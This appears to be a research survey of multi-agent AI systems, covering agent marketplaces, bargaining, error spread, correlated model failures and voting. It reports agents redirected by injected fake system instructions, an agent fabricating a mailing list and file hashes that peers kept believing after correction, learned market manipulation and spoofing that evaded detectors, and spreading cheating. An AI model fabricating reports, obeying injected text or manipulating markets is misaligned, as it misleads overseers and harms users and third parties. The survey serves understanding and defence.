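DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution meets the theorem's assumptions. Each side must be sure that the code it examines is the code that will act, and the code must not reveal its side's private information before the other side has committed. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where the copies can examine each other but report only what both programs allow. Even then, the agents must settle on one of the many outcomes the theorem permits, some of which are wasteful, and agents from different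 developers may apply different standards of fairness.

### Language-model agents in a market

Agents that can converse with little effort might reduce information asymmetry in ordinary shopping, where nobody has much reason to hide the facts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. At first, the customer's agent didn't know which restaurants met these requirements or what they charged, and the restaurants' agents didn't know the customer's budget. The agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. A purchase was worth twice the usual price if it met every requirement and nothing if it missed one, and the score was this value minus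 the price paid.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible total score. With a realistic search tool, the commercial models still did better than a customer who knew every menu and price but not the amenities, and who bought from the cheapest restaurant, so the agents had evidently learned about the amenities by asking.

But they did not compare offers well. In a test with three identical businesses, the first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and the third hardly ever won. The first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases and a 4.5-fold advantage in the mildest. A business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or cutting its prices. The total score also fell when the list of search results grew from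 three to a hundred, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted text disguised as system instructions to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

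Unlike the loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, these losses come from agents' mistakes. Better models can correct those mistakes, and the models in the experiment are now old. Bansal and colleagues also kept the market static, with no agent learning from earlier rounds, so sellers could not discover that they could all keep prices high.

### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents bargain over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which bargained with the other agents on Slack without consulting the employee. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the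 much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

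In the mixed runs, participants also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Higher prices only move money from one colleague to another, but a missed deal may be a real loss. We can't tell from the experiment how much was lost, because another participant may have made the deal instead.

People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people can't tell a good bargaining agent from a poor one, they have little reason to pay more for the good one, and the market for agents could become like Akerlof's market for cars.

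Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no significant effect on their chance of selling or on the prices they paid. Their items did sell for about $6 more, mostly because these participants had set higher asking prices.

The agents also lacked information about their own users. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. All the participants were volunteers bargaining with colleagues, so the experiment offers little evidence of how agents would behave if their users wanted them to deceive.

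### Trading agents that learned to mislead

Older research on simulated financial markets shows that an agent can learn to mislead others merely by pursuing profit. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied a benchmark calculated from the prices of recent trades. One trader also held contracts outside the market whose value depended on the benchmark, so it could profit by overpaying for shares. If paying $1 too much for each of 10 shares raised the benchmark by 5 cents, the trader would lose $10 on the shares but gain $50 on contracts covering 1,000 units.

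Some versions of this trader used simple fixed rules, and others learned a strategy through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent using rewards. Hammond and colleagues report that an agent trained only to maximise its profit learned to manipulate the benchmark. Its profit from trading fell, but its profit from the contracts rose by more. Shearer and Rauterberg found that manipulation reduced the traders' combined gains within the market. It also harmed anyone outside the market who held the opposite side of such contracts, even though they had never dealt with the agent.

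Spoofing is a more direct deception, in which a trader places orders it doesn't intend to carry out so that others see demand that isn't there. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulate a market where some traders predict prices from the list of open orders and others ignore it. Only the first group can be misled. They could protect themselves by ignoring the list, but they would then lose the information in the honest orders. In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) worked out when a learning algorithm would discover spoofing by itself, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favoured it.

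Detection can reduce the damage from spoofing without ending it. Hammond and colleagues describe later work in which Wang and Wellman adapted a spoofing strategy to evade a series of improving detectors. The adapted strategy evaded them, but its disguised orders misled other traders less.

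## An invented mailing list that spread through a team of agents

Agents can also mislead one another by accident. In June 2025, four agents with a common goal spent four days looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up. They were part of the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. According to its *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent had a computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and they shared a group chat. They ran for two hours a day and kept their own written memories between sessions.

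The agents had decided to write an interactive story called *Resonance* and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3, an OpenAI model, was in charge of finding a venue. It had already made up a budget and a phone when it began referring to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

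These two agents, together with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, then tried to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but they kept searching. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a summary written by a language model, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. Software calculates such a hash from a file's contents, so o3 must have invented these too. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. After four days, the agents accepted that there had never been a list. The party went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests.

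### Why the agents kept believing in the list

The failure was miscoordination, since all four agents shared the goal of a successful party and o3 gained nothing by inventing the list. The claim was hard to dismiss because each agent had its own documents and emails, so the others couldn't easily check whether o3 had such a list. Unlike in a hidden profile, where an agent fails to mention information that only it has, o3 made a false claim about something that only it could have known.

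The shared file then made the claim look better supported than it was. An empty file with the right name suggests that the contacts once existed and someone lost them. The file also came from a second agent, although Sonnet's only source was o3.

Persistent memory made the belief harder to correct. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into their memories as facts. To end the search, a correction had to change four sets of notes, and an agent that accepted it could pick up the belief again from one that hadn't. The agents also falsely believed that their sign-up form had lost some responses, and a staff member later gave them the same explanation: one of them had probably made this up, and then all of them had recorded it.

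In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan quotes a later AI Digest review that attributes the waste to "sycophantic agreement" and estimates it at more than eight hours. AI Digest did not rerun the project without the file or the memories, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, or whether each made the other's effect worse.

Useful information did not spread as well among the same four agents. Gemini made good illustrations for the story and emailed one to the others, who ignored it. Links between agents are evidently not enough for an idea to spread, and AI Digest doesn't know why some information entered the group's memory and some did not.

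### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim in much the same way as an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. The model has three ingredients:

- *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one neighbour that has it, in one round of messages.
- *δ* is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in one round.
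- *A* is a table of links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.

Suppose *β* = 0.1 and an agent reads two neighbours that both have the error. It escapes with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it adopts the error with a probability of 0.19. More generally, if *s* is the probability that an agent has the error now, its probability in the next round is

(1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*) × (chance that at least one neighbour passes the error on)

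While the error is still rare, the chances from different neighbours almost simply add up, and the formula for the whole team becomes

*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*) *s*(*t*)

Here *s*(*t*) lists the probabilities for all the agents in round *t*, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The first part is the error that agents keep, and the second is the error they pick up from neighbours.

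After the first few rounds, this formula multiplies the error by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*) each round, where *ρ*(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, *ρ*(*A*) is that number. The error grows if the multiplier exceeds 1, which happens when *βρ*(*A*)/*δ* exceeds 1.

For ten agents with *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.4, the results are:

| Team structure | *ρ*(*A*) | *βρ*(*A*)/*δ* | Multiplier per round |
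|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: each agent exchanges messages with two others | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Star: nine agents exchange messages only with a central one | 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Fully linked: each agent reads all the others | 9 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The star's eigenvalue is 3 because an error at the centre can reach nine agents in one step and come back from each of them in the next. Two steps therefore multiply the exposure by nine, or by three per step.

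The error dies out in the ring and the star but grows in the fully linked group. Agents there keep correcting it, so under the full formula it levels off when about 47% of them have it at any time.

The threshold describes the long-run trend, which can differ from what happens at first. If an error starts at the centre of the star, the average number of agents that have it rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first round before it declines. The average falls immediately, to 0.7, if the error starts at the edge.

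The threshold is also not useful for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's output. Nothing an agent passes on comes back to it, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the formula never predicts growth. But an error can still reach the last agent, which often writes the final result. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

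### Measurements in different team structures

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, although some of these teams had an agent whose role was to review the work.

They also fitted *β* and *δ* to the spread of an error in four team structures:

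| Structure | *β* | *δ* | Agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh, in which agents broadcast to one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

The correction rate was close to zero in all four. If *δ* were 0.025 in the ring of ten agents, *βρ*(*A*)/*δ* would be 8 instead of 0.5. When agents hardly ever correct an error, the structure mostly determines how fast the error spreads. In the six frameworks, the error moved through the chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers in a star once the central agent had it, and reached nearly every agent in a mesh within three steps.

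The fitted *β* ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, although the model treats it as a property of the agents, not the structure. An agent that reads many messages may give less weight to each, which would explain the low value for the mesh.

In both star-shaped frameworks, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team. An error that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent adopted it.

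The highest rates are probably close to a worst case. In the test of the six frameworks, Xie and colleagues put the false notice into the first agent's system instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final result, except in one setting, where it did in 47% of tasks. Attackers can succeed much more often by wording a message so that agents will trust it and pass it on.

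Late correction also leaves more to repair. On average, the error had contaminated one round of work when someone intervened at the second step of a project, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth. These figures measure how much erroneous work had accumulated, so they don't show whether the agents resisted correction. The AI Village is better evidence of resistance, though it is a single case with models from 2025.

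In Hammond and colleagues' rewriting experiment with the long-obsolete GPT-3.5, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining facts. This was a gradual loss of many facts rather than the spread of one error.

### Agents that correct an error or spoil a right answer

In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent can pick up the error only from a neighbour that already has it. Real agents can also turn a correct answer they receive into a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with IE-Prop, a method that estimates after a run which agents were probably wrong.

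For each message, IE-Prop uses the text of the exchange to estimate two adjustments to the receiver's risk of error. One applies if the sender was right and the other if it was wrong. The method then averages them according to the sender's own estimated risk:

adjustment = (1 − *r*) × (effect if the sender was right) + *r* × (effect if the sender was wrong)

where *r* is the chance that the sender was wrong. If the receiver seems to have caught a mistake, the second effect can be negative, so that a doubtful sender lowers the receiver's estimated risk. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, ruled this out.

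Ganguly and colleagues tested the two methods on teams of four agents that answered maths, medical and general questions. They scored each method by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher than PropUQ-MAS on average. In chains, carrying the risk estimates forward from agent to agent scored 0.655, compared with 0.631 for using only each sender's local risk.

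IE-Prop also had some success where the sender had been right, with scores between 0.68 and 0.88 on medical questions. The receiver can't have simply copied the sender's mistake in those cases. The gains are modest and come from small models, and the effects are statistical associations, so they don't show that a particular message caused an error. But the results suggest that a single adoption rate and a single correction rate don't fully describe how errors arise in a team.

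### How values and harmful ideas spread

Agents can influence one another's attitudes as well as their factual beliefs. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured this for 56 values, such as equality, ambition and respect for tradition, from a standard psychological survey. An agent answered ten questions about a value after reading answers from five other agents, some of them instructed to strongly endorse or reject that value. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10.

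When the average score of the answers an agent read shifted by one point, its own score shifted by an average of 0.32 to 0.61 points, depending on the model. Values that concern the welfare of others, such as helpfulness and social justice, shifted least. A confident tone had some effect by itself. For ten of the values, confident answers that didn't mention the value moved agents about a third as far as answers that did.

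Liu and colleagues then placed one influenced agent in teams with different structures and measured how far the final answers moved. They compared the results with a simple prediction:

effect = susceptibility × share of the final agents it can reach ÷ (1 + number of agents it reads)

The division accounts for an agent being less affected by one outside influence when it reads many other agents. For example, an agent with a susceptibility of 0.6 that reads two others and can reach every final agent has a predicted effect of 0.2.

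The prediction explained only 12% of the variation across 144 combinations of value, structure and position. It worked fairly well in meshes, but in stars the effects tended to be smaller where it predicted larger ones. The formula differs from *βρ*(*A*)/*δ*, so this isn't a direct test of the threshold, but it suggests that a diagram of the team and an average susceptibility predict the outcome poorly. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the way language models interact, but some of it may be due to noise or a fault in the formula.

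Their results don't show which structure is safest, because the teams ranged from 4 to 11 nodes and the scores depend on team size. Averages can also hide a local problem. In a further set of tests, among the final agents, the one that moved most moved about 2.4 times as far as the average.

In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues had one agent plan an opinion piece, a second write it and a third polish it. They told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plan scored 7.0 for detachment and the polished article 6.9. Without the instruction, both scored 3.0. The slant was almost as strong after two handoffs, although this was a small experiment with one small model.

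Harmful ideas may be easier to contain. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of misaligned ideas and behaviour between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. This could be because models are trained to avoid harmful conduct, while an outdated notice or a mailing list doesn't look wrong. But the foundation suggests that the result may instead reflect the difficulty of simulating such spread realistically, since researchers have to guess which ideas would spread in a real group. It also points to work by Weckbecker and colleagues on ideas that spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out.

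Evidence from larger groups is less reassuring. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper in which cheating spread through a group of 100 maths agents while others tried to counter it. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. However, similar behaviour does not prove that it spread between agents, since it can also be a correlated failure.

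### Remedies

In the fully linked group of ten agents, *βρ*(*A*)/*δ* was 2.25. Halving the adoption rate or doubling the correction rate would reduce it to 1.125, which is still above the threshold. Doing both would reduce it to 0.56. Letting each agent read only three others would instead reduce it to 0.75.

With fewer links, agents also share less of their useful information, and a team with a hidden profile needs the facts that each member holds. The AI Digest review that Carrigan quotes describes a contest to win computer games in which agents announced which games they were beating. Agents that copied these choices scored more than they would have alone. Without the group chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first.

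Xie and colleagues instead left the links in place and checked the messages. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets through claims that follow from the record, and returns claims that contradict it to the sender with the evidence. It marks the remaining claims as unverified or checks them against outside sources. They tested three versions against planted errors, some of them disguised:

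| Method | Error-free, usable results | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 |
| Software marks unverified claims | 88% | 21,200 |
| Software also checks unverified claims from central agents | 91% | 30,800 |
| Software checks all unverified claims | 93% | 57,600 |

Marking unverified claims brought most of the benefit of checking them all and used well under half the resources. Two existing defences kept the error out of more than three quarters of the results, but they often also stopped the work, so fewer than one result in six was both error-free and usable.

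Finding an error helped little unless the software also blocked it. Without blocking, only 3% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no defence. Similarly, in the AI Village, people repeatedly and correctly identified the false claim but didn't remove it from the agents' notes.

A record of each file's origin would have helped there too. If the empty file had been labelled as created by Sonnet on o3's word, the other agents could have seen that it was not independent evidence for o3's claim. The label would have to be saved with the claim in each agent's memory, because a note that mentions only the list would not show that the claim came from o3.

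A monitor that reads only the chat would also miss part of the spread, because the mailing list spread through several channels. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *CASPIAN* mainly to detect attacks. It tracks influence through messages, shared memory, tools and agents' actions, and looks for influence that grows and reinforces itself across these channels.

In a structured handoff, the sender fills in a form instead of writing a free-form message, with required fields such as where a fact came from and who has checked it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that AI Village agents already write handoff notes for their future sessions, but that agents can also pick up a hallucination, document it and base decisions on it. A form makes it easier to notice a missing fact, such as the departure airport in the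 flight booking. It is less reliable at catching an invented one, because an agent that can make up a hash can make up an entry for any field. Ordinary software should therefore fill in whatever it can verify. For the mailing list, it could have opened the file and recorded that it contained no contacts.

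## Copies of one model that make the same choice

Copies of one model can fail in the same way without exchanging messages, unlike the false mailing list, which spread because agents passed it on to one another. In an Anthropic experiment in August 2026, 30 copies started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a git branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and all 18 named it "mvp-game-loop". A shared repository can hold only one branch of a given name, so duplicates conflict.

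In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject. Several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

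Agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information in front of them. Anthropic found that when all three are the same, agents act alike even with a huge range of options. It expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude.

### When everyone makes the sensible choice

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

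Suppose ten agents share a system that has room for one new job a minute, and the first request to arrive gets the slot. If each agent asks once a minute, each gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests a minute and gets about 99.5% of the slots. The other nine have the same reason to speed up. Once all ten ask at that rate, each gets a tenth of the slots again, but the system has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten. This congestion is an equilibrium because an agent that slowed down alone would get almost no slots.

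Agents built on different models could cause the same congestion, because they would have the same incentive. Copies of one model would probably cause it faster, since they are likely to think of the same trick at the same time. The run shows how many requests the agents wasted, but not how many jobs they lost, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled. A limit on requests per agent would remove the incentive. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

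The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game is repeated, cooperating can earn more overall, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. In Anthropic's repeated version, the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply cut their rewards. They could communicate in this game, so similarity may not be the only reason their choices matched.

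In some situations, an agent succeeds only by differing from the majority. In the minority game, an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used it to ask what a better model is worth when competitors have it too. Suppose the two sides are roads, and ordinary agents take road A 60% of the time. Stronger agents notice this and take road B 80% of the time. If a share *f* of all the agents are strong, the share on road A is:

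0.6(1 − *f*) + 0.2*f* = 0.6 − 0.4*f*

This drops below one half when *f* exceeds 25%. Road B is then the crowded road, and most of the strong agents choose it because of their better judgement.

Chong and colleagues tested the prediction with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro (the strong agents) and the rest a smaller, weaker Gemini model. Each agent gained a point for winning a round and lost one for losing it. A single strong agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the weaker ones, but this was within the margin of error. Two or three strong agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than the weaker agents. They ran each combination only one to three times. The reversal also doesn't prove that the strong agents had worked out what the others would choose, because six of 11 agents following any shared rule would usually form the majority and lose.

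### Choosing differently

Two copies that always give the same answer to the same question can choose differently only if something differs between them, such as a random number. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way may pick the same obscure thing. Having a model list many valid answers and then choose one at random helped copies give different answers.

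Randomness was less helpful in the minority game. When Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, the strong agents' choices became less alike in two of the three mixed groups with more than one strong agent, but the strong agents didn't gain a clear advantage. Few of them seem to have used the number as a coin toss. Even if they had, tossing a coin for a fixed fraction of their choices would only have raised the share of strong agents at which their advantage reverses. In the road example, if half the agents are strong, they must leave more than two thirds of their choices to a coin to avoid that reversal, and at that rate their better judgement helps them little.

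Copies can also divide the work by talking. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With this setup, copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found only 12 of them.

In that task, an agent that missed a flaw did not harm the other agents' work. Copies had more trouble when their work had to fit together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which had to be merged to become part of the game. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests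 and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared code and merged most of its changes.

Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Anthropic didn't test swarms of different models, so the conflicts may have come from poor teamwork in general, not from the agents being copies.

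### What correlation does to a majority vote

Developers often run several agents on one question and take the majority answer. If nine agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 98% of the time. If the nine are exact copies that always give the same answer, the majority answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one agent.

Most groups fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between two agents' errors, averaging *n* agents reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

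effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine agents with *r* = 0.5, this is 9/5 = 1.8. Adding more agents never takes it above 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The effective number doesn't give the accuracy of a vote, which also depends on how the errors overlap. The simplest case with *r* = 0.5 is a group that behaves like exact copies on a random half of the questions and like independent agents on the rest:

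| Nine agents, each right 80% of the time | Effective number | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 9 | 98% |
| Copies on half the questions (*r* = 0.5) | 1.8 | 89% |
| Exact copies (*r* = 1) | 1 | 80% |

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem, because their errors are correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.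 A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

Newer tests have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

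*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

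Kohli estimated that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on such tasks. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

Even an accurate figure for *r* can mislead. Suppose three models each answer the same four yes-or-no questions and get two wrong. In both cases below, every pair of models has exactly one wrong answer in common, so the correlation between their errors is zero.

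| | Model 1 is wrong on | Model 2 is wrong on | Model 3 is wrong on | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 4 only |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Combining models rarely did better than using the best single model.

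However, a developer has to identify the best single model before using it, which usually requires a test with known answers. A vote can still protect a developer who would otherwise have chosen a worse model.

### Testing whether more agents help

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, published a method in November 2026 for estimating the reliability of a whole team from tests of its members. It has three steps. Developers first test each agent on each kind of input and estimate a range for its failure rate. They then write down how the failures combine, which for a vote among three agents gives:

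system failure rate = *V* + (1 − *V*) × (chance that at least two agents fail)

Here *V* is the chance that the voting step itself fails, for example because of a bug in the vote-counting software. Adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below *V*. Finally, developers weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied this to agents that read official hazard warnings for chemicals from a web page. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances. On substances with several warnings, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 10% of runs and a small Qwen model failed in 43%. If the failures are independent, the two weaker models fail together in about 0.10 × 0.43 = 4.3% of runs and can outvote the model that was right. The vote actually failed once in 70 runs, which was much better than Qwen but not clearly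 better than GPT-5-mini. If the voting step itself had failed 5% of the time, the vote would have lost most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The method accounts for shared causes by assuming that a fraction of the best agent's failures affect all three agents. Because the best agent hardly ever fails here, the method assumes almost no shared failures, even though the two weaker models might share a weakness. Nine substances are also too few to establish whether the vote was worse than the best agent.

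### The case for similarity

Similar agents have an advantage when they need to make the same choice, such as which way to move for an ambulance. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded partners for naming the same thing, copies of one model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies, whether or not the task rewarded matching.

An agent may also find it easier to predict a copy of itself. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told agents that their partners ran the same model but didn't let them communicate. In two-player games, two leading models consistently did better than the equilibrium game theory predicts for players who can't coordinate. Results were much worse in teams of four or more. Similarity can also make unwanted cooperation easier, as when identical sellers match each other's prices.

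Agents that all act on the same correct judgement can benefit a system. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the number of language models grew. The researchers then showed every agent the same false commentary, which said the estimate of this value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders. Using a mix of models might not have prevented this, because every agent received the false information.

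### Tests of mixed teams

Mixing models can improve some parts of a team's work while making others worse. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, had teams of three agents play a survival game. Some tasks required several agents to act together, such as striking a target in the same turn, while others needed only individual skill. They compared each of six mixed teams with the average score of the same models when each played with its own copies. All six did worse on the joint tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, and five did better on the others, for an average gain of 1.1 points. The loss was large, since even the best model playing with its own copies scored only 17.5% on the joint tasks. One possible reason is that the models planned and communicated differently, but six teams in one game are only early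 evidence.

Results also conflict for teams that answer questions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a logic test, teams of different models beat equally large teams built on the best single model, even when the single-model teams used varied prompts. But *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two sound earlier studies with opposite results. Mixing models improved the answers in one, while copies of a single model did better in the other.

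Differences in quality may explain part of the conflict, because adding a different model often means adding a weaker one. When Chen compared groups of equal quality, the group whose errors were less correlated did better. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen for quality and for making different errors beat teams chosen for quality alone. Developers therefore need to measure which models fail on different questions, and can't simply pick models from different companies.

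Even a real drop in correlation may bring only a small benefit. If two models check a claim, the danger is that both accept it although it is false. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation *r* between their errors, both do so at a rate of:

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In this example, that would reduce the rate at which both models err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 17.5% would have about the same effect. Gorbett and colleagues measured the models' verdicts from their internal activity in two ways. Pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer false claims together than pairs from the same family by one measure, and slightly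 more by the other.

Mixing models also doesn't stop errors from spreading through agents' messages. The agents that searched for the invented mailing list ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they contradict neither themselves nor each other, so the check misses their shared error.

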